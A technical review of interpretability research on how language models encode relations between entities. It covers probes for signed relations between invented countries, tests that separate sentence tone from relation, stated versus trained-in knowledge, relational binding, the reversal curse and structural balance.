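The probe is less likely to be reading tone if models keep a separate record of how each person or country feels. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The model wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, the researchers averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

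These directions mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant at the current point in the text. They did not by themselves persistently track any particular entity's emotional state, but the model could recover that state when the text mentioned the entity again. In 16 test texts, two people had different emotions and a later sentence referred to both. At a word such as "her", the early layers showed little sign of emotion. In later layers, the emotion of the person referred to reappeared, while the other person's stayed low.

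Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to train a probe for a lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of its training data. If the model does represent a lasting state, they suspect it does so non-linearly, or in information that attention can retrieve later.

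A probe for signed relations could fail in the same way. The results also suggest that a probe may work better on hidden states from a later mention of the pair than on those from the sentence that first describes it, if the model looks up an entity's state only when the text mentions that entity again.

The closest this study came to finding a relation was in conversations. The model had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. The second set also seemed to reflect how the current speaker might react. Both sets applied to any two speakers, so they distinguish between roles in a conversation and would not directly show which of two countries is hostile to the other when neither is a speaker.

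### Test sentences that separate tone from relation

A sentence has one overall tone but can describe several relations. In Park and colleagues' example, "X supported Y for criticizing Z", X is positive toward Y, and both are negative toward Z. A test set can use sentences like this if the probe's input identifies the pair being tested. A probe that receives only the hidden state at the full stop must give the same answer for every pair in the sentence. The researcher can instead give the probe a separate vector for each entity, or add a phrase such as "Velmora's attitude to Ostrand:" and use the hidden state at its end.

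In the table, the arrow points from the country that holds the attitude to the country it concerns. The middle column shows the labels a probe would predict if it had learned the relation, and the last column shows the labels it would predict if it had learned only tone.

| Sentence | Correct labels | Answer from tone alone |
|---|---|---|
| Velmora praised Ostrand for attacking Kethia. | Velmora → Ostrand: positive; Ostrand → Kethia: negative; Velmora → Kethia: negative (implied) | The same label for all three pairs |
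| Velmora attacked Ostrand for praising Kethia. | Velmora → Ostrand: negative; Ostrand → Kethia: positive; Velmora → Kethia: negative (implied) | The same label for all three pairs, probably the one it gave above |
| Velmora praised Kethia for attacking Ostrand. | Velmora → Kethia: positive; Kethia → Ostrand: negative; Velmora → Ostrand: negative (implied) | The same label for all three pairs, probably the one it gave above |
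| Velmora does not trust Ostrand. | Velmora → Ostrand: negative | Positive from the word "trust", but negative from the whole sentence |
| Velmora has closed its ports to ships from Ostrand until further notice. | Velmora → Ostrand: negative | Neutral |
| After the deadly earthquake, Velmora sent rescue teams to Ostrand. | Velmora → Ostrand: positive | Negative or neutral |

The implied labels require an inference, so a study should score them separately from the stated ones. In each of the first three sentences, one stated relation is positive and the other is negative. A probe that reads only tone gives both the same label, so it gets at most one right. If a sentence counts as correct only when both labels are right, such a probe scores zero, while random guessing between positive and negative would score 25%.

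A phrase about geography can add a neutral pair, as in "Velmora, which lies west of Sarune, praised Ostrand for attacking Kethia." A probe that gives all three stated pairs the same label, based on the sentence's tone, will get exactly one right, which is no better than guessing.

A study should have people label its negated sentences rather than simply reverse the original labels, because negating a statement doesn't always reverse the relation. "Velmora does not trust Ostrand" is clearly negative, but "Velmora has not attacked Ostrand" only denies one hostile act, so the relation could still be negative, neutral or positive. Negation has also had different effects in work on emotion and sentiment. In the later layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a statement about not feeling an emotion brought the response for that emotion close to zero, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that negation reversed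 the sign of sentiment.

Calmly worded sentences are a good test of whether a probe relies on keywords, and the hostile and friendly versions can even use the same words. "Velmora has moved its tariff on Ostrand's steel from 2% to 60%" is hostile, and swapping the two numbers makes it friendly. But a model that understands tariffs might also represent the hostile version as bad news, so the probe could still be reading tone. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the dose of a painkiller in a prompt. In later layers, a dangerous dose produced a stronger response along the direction for "terrified". Sentences that describe several pairs with different relations are therefore a better test, because even a perfect measure of overall tone would give every pair the same answer.

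They still allow a probe to succeed by detecting the tone of the nearest verb, which is plausible given how local the emotion directions were. In "Velmora praised Ostrand for attacking Kethia", the verb between each pair of neighbouring names has the same sign as their relation. The sentence "Velmora, after praising Ostrand, attacked Kethia" tests for this shortcut. The word "attacked" stands between Ostrand and Kethia, but the sentence does not say how those two are related. A probe that labels the pair negative has probably relied on the verb.

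*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), a study of question answering, has another useful design. Its prompts list invented relations in lines such as "the enemy of Amber = Dana" and then ask questions such as who the enemy of Amber's friend is. In a simplified version with four people, everyone has one friend, one enemy and one person who is neither, which makes two of the six pairs friends, two enemies and two neutral. Each list contains "friend" and "enemy" equally often, so neither its overall tone nor any single name predicts how two people are related. A probe could use the same lists, although the word next to a pair of names would still reveal some of the answers.

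Finally, a researcher can measure how much of a probe's score comes from tone. Tigges and colleagues derived their sentiment direction from simple film reviews. The same direction, without any training on relations, could serve as a baseline on the relation test set. The researcher could also remove it from every hidden state,

h′ = h − (v·h)v

where v has length 1, and train the probe again. A large drop would suggest that the original probe relied heavily on tone. If the score holds up, other emotional information might still explain it. Among the 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main axis from negative to positive accounted for only 26% of the variation, so removing a single direction could leave much of the difference between, say, anger and gratitude.

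## Is the probe reading the prompt or something learned in training?

The running example tests only stated relations, the ones a prompt expresses. If a probe labels "Velmora attacked Ostrand" negative, that is at most evidence that the model has read the sentence. Testing stored relations, which the model learned in training, requires a prompt that doesn't state the relation, such as the bare names "North Korea and South Korea". If a probe labels that pair negative, the information must come from the model's training or from the labels used to train the probe.

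Suppose two studies each report 90% accuracy at classifying relations between countries as negative, neutral or positive, one using sentences about invented countries and the other using only the names of real ones. We can't infer from the first result what the model knows about world politics, or from the second whether it would follow a report of a new conflict. The likely shortcuts also differ. In the first study, the word "attacked" may reveal the label, while in the second, the probe may have learned that North Korea is on bad terms with most countries.

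Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote descriptions of made-up groups, so the probe was reading relations stated in the prompt. Diera and Scherp used sentences such as "A and B are connected", which don't say what the relation is, so it had to come from training. Popovič and Färber set out to study recall, but their prompts contained a sentence that expressed the relation between two real entities, so their probe could have been reading either the prompt or something learned in training.

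### How models keep track of stated relations

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gave an early demonstration with BART and T5, using texts in which the situation changes. In a text game, for example, a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key. The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't state this. A probe classified each proposition, such as "the key is in the chest", as true, false or unknown.

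With T5, the probe got every proposition right for 96.9% of entities and pairs of entities, compared with 81.8% for always predicting the most frequent outcome and 74.5% for a model with random weights. The gap was wider for complete situations, which the probe got entirely right 53.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% and 11.3% respectively. The advantage was smaller on a second set of texts, about pouring liquids between beakers. The probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, while assuming that nothing had changed was right for 62.7%.

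Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used this information. They took two texts that started with the same situation, one emptying the first beaker and the other emptying the second. They then copied the hidden states for the second beaker's description from the text that emptied it into the other text. Neither text had emptied both beakers, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 wrote next were consistent with both being empty. Without the change, the figures were 37.9% for one text and 29.1% for the other.

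When a text describes several relations, the model also has to keep track of which entity goes with which, a task called relational binding. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies this task in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. In one example, a text describes where a table and a brush were manufactured and designed. The brush is the second entity and "designed in" is the second relation, so the word "France", where the brush was designed, gets the index pair (2, 2).

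The researchers recorded the hidden state at each such word after layer 15. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds the few directions in which the hidden states vary most closely with the indices. Two to five directions were enough for a near-perfect fit. Across 13 patterns of text, some with relations missing for some entities, R² stayed around 0.95. Along the top two directions, the hidden states formed a rough grid, with the entity's index on one axis and the relation's on the other.

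For their interventions, they asked questions that do not name the relation. One text gives the birthplaces and current homes of several people. The question is which city goes with Jose if Perm goes with Sean, and the model has to work out that Perm is where Sean lives now. The correct answer is Berlin. The researchers made three kinds of change:

- They moved the hidden state of "Berlin" to different points on the grid. The model's score for Berlin was highest in the cell where the word belonged and fell as they moved it away.
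- They disturbed the hidden states along the grid's directions, which lowered accuracy sharply. Disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.
- They shifted the relation index of the example city ("Perm") by one. The score of the original answer fell, and the score of the answer that fitted the next relation rose.

This is good evidence that the models use the grid to find answers. But the indices record only the order in which a text introduces things, so a model could store Ostrand under "first country, second relation" without distinguishing sanctions from aid.

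One other experiment does concern meaning, with some texts saying that Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. Jobs with similar relations to Bob had similar hidden states within the same few directions. This grouping resembles a signed relation, but the tone of "hates" and "dislikes" could also produce it.

Dai and colleagues also tried the directions from one subject area on texts about another, with mixed results. Accuracy improved once they added a correction to the hidden states. But in their formula the correction is different for each index pair, so applying it requires the indices that the probe is supposed to predict. The improvement is therefore little evidence of how well the probe would work on a new subject.

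### Who did what to whom

Order of introduction is not enough to say which country imposed the sanctions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that a hidden state combines each word (the filler) with its grammatical function (the role). If f is the vector for a filler and r the vector for its role, the state for a whole sentence is approximately

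h ≈ W · vec(Σ f rᵀ) + b

Each product f rᵀ is a table of numbers. The sum adds the tables for subject, verb and object, and vec writes the result as one long vector. W and b then convert that vector to the model's coordinates.

Suppose Velmora's vector is (3, 1), Ostrand's is (2, 5), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "Velmora sanctioned Ostrand" becomes a table with (3, 1) in its first column and (2, 5) in its second. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) returns the first column, which is Velmora's vector, so Velmora is the subject. "Ostrand sanctioned Velmora" gives the same two columns in the opposite order.

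To test the idea, Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In three language models, the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the hidden state at the full stop. They then calculated the weights of linear probes directly from the fitted formula. These probes recovered the subject, verb and object about as accurately as trained probes.

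The calculated probes still depended on labels, because fitting the formula required the correct filler for each role. Every sentence in the probing experiments was also in the active voice, so the first noun was always the one who acted, and a probe could have relied on word order alone. Passive sentences such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would test for this, because the one who acts comes last.

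### Relations learned in training

A test for relations learned in training needs a prompt that doesn't state them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tested five language models on facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, a separate probe used the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name to predict the first token of the answer, such as a person's birthplace. Each probe was trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest.

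The study measured success by mean reciprocal rank. The correct answer scores 1 if the probe ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Averaged over the models, the score at the best layer was 0.69 for people and between 0.44 and 0.58 for the other categories. The best layers were roughly 50% to 80% of the way through the models.

For people, the score was already 0.44 at layer 0. That layer holds only a fixed vector for the last token of the name, so the score there must come from that token and from how common each answer is. For example, a surname can suggest a country or a native language even if the model has never read about the person.

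The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is better evidence of stored facts, but some of it may come from the first name, which later layers can also use and which may narrow down the country further. Invented people with realistic names would be a useful control. The model cannot have learned anything about them, so comparing the probe's scores for invented and real people would show how much the names alone contribute.

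The result also held on facts from a human-curated dataset. The test included only facts for which the model itself ranked the answer among its top three. In three models, the probe's first choice was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

A model may have stored a relation even if the probe scores low on names. In another experiment, the researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, so the names could give no hints. When training could adjust the subjects' vectors, a linear readout recovered the facts from those vectors almost perfectly. When the researchers froze the vectors at random values, sufficiently large models still learned every fact, but they stored the facts in the attention and MLP weights, so the readout from the vectors fell to chance.

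A larger model might likewise retrieve the relation between two countries only when something in the prompt makes it relevant, so it is worth testing both the bare names and a prompt that ends with a question about the relation.

### When the probe and the model disagree

Most studies score a probe against the correct labels. The model's own answers, including the wrong ones, also matter for finding out what it has learned. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) scored probes against both. They asked two models about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity or truth. They then trained a probe to predict the model's answer from its hidden state for the sentence alone.

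Llama 3.1 8B was poor at telling opinions from facts. Its answers had an F1 of 0.63, slightly below the 0.64 for always choosing the more common label. But the probe predicted those answers with an F1 of 0.88, so the hidden states contained the model's judgement, even though it was often wrong. Scoring the probe only against the correct labels could have hidden this.

These were properties of sentences, not relations between entities, but the same comparison would work for countries. If a model wrongly answers that two countries are allies and the probe also labels them as allies, the label is factually wrong but correctly reflects the model's answer. The comparison is uninformative when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, as Gemma 2 2B did on subjectivity, so Valer and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied.

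In the opposite case, the probe is right and the model is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01.

Two candidates were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the candidates by output probability put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each candidate was true, and ranking by the probability it gave to "True", did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. Across the whole study, asking the model in this way was always the best output-based method, so a study that leaves it out may overstate how much knowledge is hidden.

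Even when a probe beats the model's answers, the information may have reached the output. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than guessing:

| Model's output scores | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the options well | Ranks them well | The model has the information but favours one answer too strongly |
| Near chance | Ranks them well | The information does not reach the output |
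| Near chance | Near chance | No sign of the information |

In their logic task, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank from 0.076 AUC in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The probe still picked up some information that the outputs didn't show. When a model with 4 billion parameters misjudged 82 conclusions, the probe judged 63% of them correctly.

This seems at odds with the 40% average gap that Gekhman and colleagues reported, but the tasks differ. The logic prompts contained all the premises, whereas the questions about authors, spouses and manufacturers required stored facts. A model's answers may reflect information in the prompt better than information learned in training, although the two studies also used different models and measures.

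Evidence on stored facts is mixed. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that, on factual benchmarks, choosing answers by a direction in the hidden states was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by output probabilities. But another version of the paper is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

A probe can also predict whether a model will answer correctly just by recognising easy questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by training probes on the hidden states of a second model that reads the same question. If these predict the first model's success as well as probes on its own hidden states do, the information probably comes from the question. This control identifies information particular to one model, but it cannot rule out that a relation is stored, because both models may have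 learned the same facts about North and South Korea.

### Designs that separate the two sources

Comparing different kinds of prompt can show where a probe's information comes from:

| Prompt | Label supported by the prompt | Label supported by training |
|---|---|---|
| Velmora has attacked Ostrand. | Negative | None |
| Velmora and Ostrand | None | None |
| Norway and Denmark | None | Positive |
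| Norway has sent aid to Denmark. | Positive | Positive |
| In this novel, Norway and Denmark are at war. | Negative | Positive |

When the prompt contains only the names of real countries, a probe tests for relations the model learned in training, provided that the probe has not learned the labels itself. An entity-disjoint split, in which no country appears in both the probe's training and test sets, helps rule that out. Repeating the experiment with invented countries is a useful check. If the researcher assigned their labels at random, the probe should score no better than chance on new pairs, and a higher score suggests a leak in the data.

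Sentences about invented countries test only what the model gets from the prompt, since it cannot have learned about those countries in training. With real countries, a researcher can estimate how much the prompt contributes by removing the sentence or replacing it with one about another pair. Villuri and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their logic task. Their probe reached an AUC of 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 with premises from another problem, and 0.817 with no premises, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion was by itself.

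The result depended heavily on how the false conclusions were written. When a false conclusion negated the true one, the probe scored 0.933 without the premises. When it used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe needed the premises, scoring 0.915 with them and 0.592 without. This suggests testing relation probes on sentences that are equally plausible under every label.

Prompts that contradict what the model has learned are a more direct test. Dai and colleagues used short texts about a nurse and a CEO that reveal each person's sex indirectly, through the country where they live. From the hidden state at "female", their method identified the right person with 95% accuracy when the text matched the stereotype and 94% when the text contradicted it. The method was therefore using the text rather than the association between CEOs and men.

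For signed relations, the researcher could present every pair of real countries three times, once each with a negative, a neutral and a positive statement. A probe that relied only on stored relations would match the statement a third of the time. Suppose a probe matches it 80% of the time overall, but 95% when the statement agrees with the real relation and 72.5% when it does not. The difference between 95% and 72.5% would suggest that stored relations still influence the probe.

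The same hidden states may contain both the relation stated in the prompt and the one learned in training, and the probe's training labels determine which one it detects. The researcher should therefore train one probe on the stated labels and another on the real ones. If both are accurate on new countries, the model has encoded the stated relation and kept the learned one.

*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) avoids contradictions by pairing real countries with meaningless labels, such as "Kenya = dax" and "China = fep". The model learned in training which continent Kenya is in, but it can get the label "dax" only from the prompt. The study uses such prompts to look for directions involved in selecting the right country, then removes any overlap with the directions that distinguish Africa, Asia and Europe. A similar design could give each pair of countries an arbitrary code and test whether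 separate probes can recover the code and the countries' real relation.

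## Do probes show that a model has learned direction, inverses and other rules?

A probe can label most pairs correctly and still give answers that cannot all be true. For example, it may find that Velmora shares a border with Ostrand but that Ostrand does not share one with Velmora. An ordinary accuracy score treats each pair as a separate question, whereas in the world one relation often settles another. Three kinds of rule matter most:

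| Rule | What it allows one to infer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The same relation in the other direction | If Velmora borders Ostrand, then Ostrand borders Velmora. |
| Inverse | A different relation in the other direction | If Velmora lends to Ostrand, then Ostrand borrows from Velmora. |
| Composition | A relation between the two ends of a chain | If Ida is Bo's mother and Bo is Kai's father, then Ida is Kai's grandmother. |

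High accuracy on individual pairs does not show that a model has learned a relation's rules. If a probe labels 90% of ordered pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it gets both orders of a pair right only 81% of the time, and all three relations in a chain right 73% of the time. Consistency is not enough either, because a probe that labels every pair as friends never violates the symmetry of friendship. The most informative tests use facts that follow from a rule but were never stated to the model.

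In *Relational Learning in Pre-Trained Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) propose a much stricter standard. They describe the world as a network of relations of different strengths, and count a model as having learned it if someone can reconstruct the whole network from the model, apart from the entities' names. Their relations are unordered sets of entities, so a model could meet even this standard without learning direction, such as who sanctioned whom.

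### Direction in mathematics

Mathematics is good for testing direction because definitions determine which concept includes which. A group is a set with an operation that obeys certain rules. The integers with addition are one example. In an abelian group, the order of the two inputs doesn't affect the result. Every abelian group is a group, but some groups are not abelian.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested whether concept vectors preserve such inclusions. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts. Gangloff ran the texts through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and kept the hidden state at the last token. To build each concept's vector, Gangloff averaged the hidden states over the texts about that concept and subtracted the average across all concepts, as was done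 for the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gangloff then measured how far each text's hidden state pointed along each concept's vector.

The vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related. On a scale where 1 means that texts about "abelian group" score as high on "group" as texts about groups do, the average was between 0.72 and 0.85 for a concept and its immediate parent. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for a concept two steps up, and continued to fall with distance. Two further tests, on 97 concepts and 520 pairs in which one includes the other, looked for inclusion itself:

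| Test (0.5 is chance) | Four models | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Do texts score higher on a broader concept that includes theirs than on an unrelated one at the same distance? | 0.49–0.55 | 0.50 |
| Is the score higher from the narrower concept to the broader one than the other way round? | 0.54–0.59 | 0.47 |

Every margin of error included chance, but the margins are roughly 0.1 on either side, so the vectors could still contain a weak sign of direction. All four models scored slightly above 0.5 on the second test, but they processed the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The word statistics, which were weighted counts of words and two-word phrases in those texts, also reflected distance. Once Gangloff removed the part of the models' scores that these statistics could predict, the scores no longer fell with distance.

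A trained probe did much better on the related question of whether an object belongs to a structure. Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c" and trained a linear probe to predict whether each was true. The hardest cases were near misses, in which the object belongs to a broader structure but not the narrower one. For example, S₃, which describes the ways to rearrange three objects, is a group but not an abelian group. Gangloff always tested the probe on a structure that was absent from its training data. The probe separated true statements from near misses with an AUC of about 0.85 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion. A probe trained on word counts scored 0.20, well below chance.

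Some objects belong to many structures, so a probe could do well by recognising the object alone. To test this, Gangloff replaced each hidden state with its average over all statements about the same object in the same wording. This removed the information about the structure, and the AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.43. The original probe still scored at least 0.90 when the comparison used only statements about a single object, where recognising the object could not help. The probe must therefore have used the combination of object and structure.

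This is good evidence that the models distinguish a structure from its parent. It is less direct evidence about inclusion, because no statement compared two structures, as "every group is abelian" does. The method would also apply to directed relations between countries. A researcher could train a probe to recognise true statements about which country borders, joined or colonised which, then test it on "lends to" with half the statements reversed.

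The concept vectors seem to have failed because they measure what a text is about. Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the whole numbers, although of the two only the whole numbers form an abelian group. S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it discuss the property at length. Similarly, a peace treaty would probably score high on a vector averaged over texts about hostility.

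Gangloff got better results by computing the average vectors differently. Each new vector was the average for members of c, read at the object's name in questions such as "Is x a c?", minus the average for non-members. On objects left out of the averages, the new vectors separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the original vectors.

### Inverses and composition in family trees

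Researchers can test inverses and composition more strictly if they control everything a model has read. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* uses 1,000 synthetic families of ten people each, linked by eight relations such as "husband" and "daughter". It trains models with 206 million parameters on bare statements like "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall", meaning that Emily's husband is Julian.

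For 500 families, the training data contained all 36 facts. For the other 500, the researchers withheld the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which a model could still work out from the others. For example, if Tom is Ann's husband and Leo is Tom's son, then Tom is Leo's father. Language models often fail at this kind of step, a problem called the "reversal curse". A model trained on "A is the parent of B" may be unable to say that B is the child of A.

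The researchers trained 27 models, three at each of nine strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. All 27 memorised their training data perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, the models did poorly on the withheld facts. At higher settings, some got nearly all of them right and others failed.

To find out what separated the two outcomes, the researchers compared a model that got over 98% of the withheld facts right with one that got under 40%. They fitted three probes to the hidden states s and o at the ends of two people's names:

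| Probe | Assumption about relation r |
|---|---|
| Linear | A matrix and a shift turn s into the state from which the model predicts the second name. |
| Translational | The relation adds a fixed vector: o ≈ s + v_r. |
| Bilinear | sᵀM_r o is close to 1 if the relation holds and close to 0 if it does not. |

They used 125 families to fit the probes and 125 others to test them. Each family has three possible answers for any relation, so a probe that recognised only the family and the relation would be right a third of the time. In the successful model, the bilinear probe peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9 of 12, while the other two probes stayed near or below a third. In the failed model, all three probes did poorly.

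The bilinear probe has about 800,000 weights per relation, compared with 896 for the translational probe, so some of the bilinear probe's lead over the other probes may come from flexibility. Flexibility cannot explain why the same bilinear probe worked on one model and failed on the other. The translational probe adds a fixed vector v, so it cannot represent a symmetric relation such as friendship. If adding v to x gives y and adding v to y gives x, then v must be zero.

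The researchers then tested whether the matrices followed the rules of the relations. Swapping the two people in sᵀM o is the same as transposing M (exchanging its rows and columns), so the transposed matrix for "husband" should work for "wife". In the successful model it did, but this result was almost guaranteed. Every "wife" fact is a "husband" fact with the two people swapped, so fitting the probe to each relation with the same settings gives two matrices that are exact transposes of each other, whatever the hidden states contain.

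The test of composition is more informative. In a simple example, Leo, Ann and Tom have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Leo's mother is Ann, so the matrix for "mother" has a 1 in row 1, column 2. Ann's husband is Tom, so the matrix for "husband" has a 1 in row 2, column 3. Multiplying the first matrix by the second gives a matrix whose only 1 is in row 1, column 3, which identifies Tom as Leo's father. In real hidden states, the two matrices are fitted separately, so their product need not identify fathers. In the successful model, this product and three similar ones were highly accurate in the same middle layers.

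Finally, the researchers edited each model by retraining part of one layer until it named a different husband for a woman. They then asked about facts that should change as a result, such as who the new husband's wife is and who the children's father is. Models with and without the reversal curse both learned the new fact, but only those without it reliably updated the related facts. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy correlated closely with the success of these updates (R² = 0.939).

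That figure is weaker evidence of cause than it may seem, because the models tended either to succeed or to fail, and two well-separated groups can produce a high R² whatever made them differ. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear probe did best. The researchers suggest that an edit has to come while the model is still forming the structure.

### How much training a rule requires

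Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, 2026) studied how many examples a model needs before it applies a rule to new people. They trained small models from scratch on paragraphs about invented people, which stated relations in both directions, both inverse (such as father and son) and symmetric (such as friend). Then they gave the models sentences with new names, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and checked the next word.

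With 2,000 sets of related people in the training data, the models almost never completed these sentences correctly. With 10,000, they got 95% of inverse relations and 97% of symmetric ones right. Variety of wording mattered as much as quantity. When each of the 10,000 sets came with one paragraph template instead of ten, the figures fell to 13.5% and 18.7%.

Composition was harder. Accuracy on the rule that a father's father is a grandfather stayed near zero with 50,000 sets and reached 47.6% with 100,000.

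Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may solve some of their prompts by shallow matching. The example above contains only two names, and the answer is the one that does not come immediately before the blank. A model could pass by switching names, without knowing how "father" relates to "son". Adding a third person would help, because after "A is the father of B. A is the brother of C. B is the son of", the model has to choose between A and C.

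The study also offers a different explanation of the reversal curse. Its models did far worse when a question required them to produce names in the opposite order from the training text, and this held for symmetric relations as well as inverse ones. If a model has learned what "friend" means, reversing the names should not make the question harder, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to word order. The gap nearly disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders.

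The family-tree models did learn to answer in the opposite order when weight decay was strong enough. This may be because their task was easier. Members of a family shared a surname, which left only a few candidates, whereas Zhu and colleagues drew names from a million combinations. No experiment has tested this explanation. Either way, a model may fail a reversed question even though its hidden states contain the relation, so it is useful to probe in both directions as well as ask in both.

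### Analogies and orderings

Models can represent some kinds of structure with simple geometry. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, 20 entities formed two groups of ten with the same pattern of relations, and a one-layer model had to match each entity in one group to its counterpart in the other. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to combine two relations, and only later identified matches it had not been trained on. By then it had arranged the two groups in parallel, so that adding one fixed vector to an entity's representation gave that of its counterpart.

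This ability never appeared when the data contained only 100 relations instead of the usual 10,000. Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 helped the model find matches sooner, but at 1.0 the model never found them, even though it could still combine relations. The family-tree models, though, needed weight decay of at least 1.0 to succeed. The default test also included only one match, because it held out 10% of ten.

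The researchers described two small groups in a prompt to look for the same pattern in two pretrained Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the later layers, the hidden states of matching entities moved closer together as the correct answer became more probable. This is a correlation, and the researchers note they have done little to test cause and effect. A fixed shift also failed for some kinds of structure. Gangloff compared pairs of mathematical concepts whose definitions differ by the same requirement, such as having inverses. The shifts between their vectors were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.06.

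Orderings such as "is larger than" are even simpler. If every entity has a position on a line, and a comparison depends only on the difference between two positions, then A < B and B < C guarantee A < C. Scoring each entity separately is enough to represent an ordering, but not to represent hostile blocs.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer models only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order, then tested them on pairs further apart. The models learned to compare these pairs too. With 15 entities, position along the main axis of the entities' vectors correlated at 0.96 with true rank. Further training made the models worse at distant pairs. Singh reports results from when accuracy on those pairs was highest, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

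In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, the corresponding correlation was about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months. Singh points out that months form a cycle, which does not fit on a line. That is a reasonable explanation for the lower correlation, but with only 12 months, a value of 0.41 could also easily arise by chance. The directions for digits, months and words for size were nearly at right angles, so the model does not seem to have one general direction for order. A probe trained on one kind of ranking may therefore fail on another that the model represents equally well.

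### A rule for friends and enemies

For signed relations, the best-known candidate for a rule is structural balance, which goes back to work by the psychologist Fritz Heider in 1946. As Vaccario and colleagues explain, a triangle of friendly and hostile relations is balanced if the product of its signs is positive:

x_ij · x_jk · x_ki = +1

Three mutual friends are balanced, as are two friends with a common enemy. If every pair in a network is either friendly or hostile and every triangle is balanced, the network is either a single friendly group or two groups hostile to each other. The two invented blocs are an example. A weaker version of the theory also allows three mutual enemies, so there can be more than two hostile groups.

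To test for balance, a researcher can state two sides of a triangle and withhold the third. The predicted sign of the missing side is the product of the other two:

| Velmora and Ostrand | Ostrand and Kethia | Prediction for Velmora and Kethia | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Friendly | Friendly | Friendly |
| Friendly | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
| Hostile | Friendly | Hostile | Hostile |
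| Hostile | Hostile | Friendly | No prediction |

If either stated relation is neutral, the product is zero and the theory makes no prediction. The bottom row is the most informative because both stated relations are hostile but the predicted relation is friendly. A probe that outputs "hostile" whenever the prompt mentions hostility would get only this row wrong and score 75%, so a study should report the bottom row separately.

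An enemy's enemy isn't necessarily a friend, so the prompt has to supply a rule that determines the right answers. It could say that every country belongs to one of two blocs, and that countries are friendly to their own bloc and hostile to the other. A second version could swap "friendly" and "hostile" in that rule. This reverses all four correct answers, although the statements about the three countries stay the same. If the probe's answers also reverse, the hidden states must reflect the rule as well as the tone of the two statements.

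For real relations, balance is a poor guide to which answers are correct. Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010), in *Signed Networks in Social Media*, counted triangles in three online networks: trust between reviewers on Epinions, friends and foes on Slashdot, and votes on who should become a Wikipedia administrator. When they ignored the direction of the links, 91% to 94% of the triangles were balanced. But most links were positive, so 58% to 68% of the triangles would have been balanced even with the signs shuffled at random.

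Their counts also make it possible to work out how often the rule would have filled in a missing side correctly:

| Two known sides | Predicted third side | Epinions | Slashdot | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | Positive | 98% | 97% | 96% |
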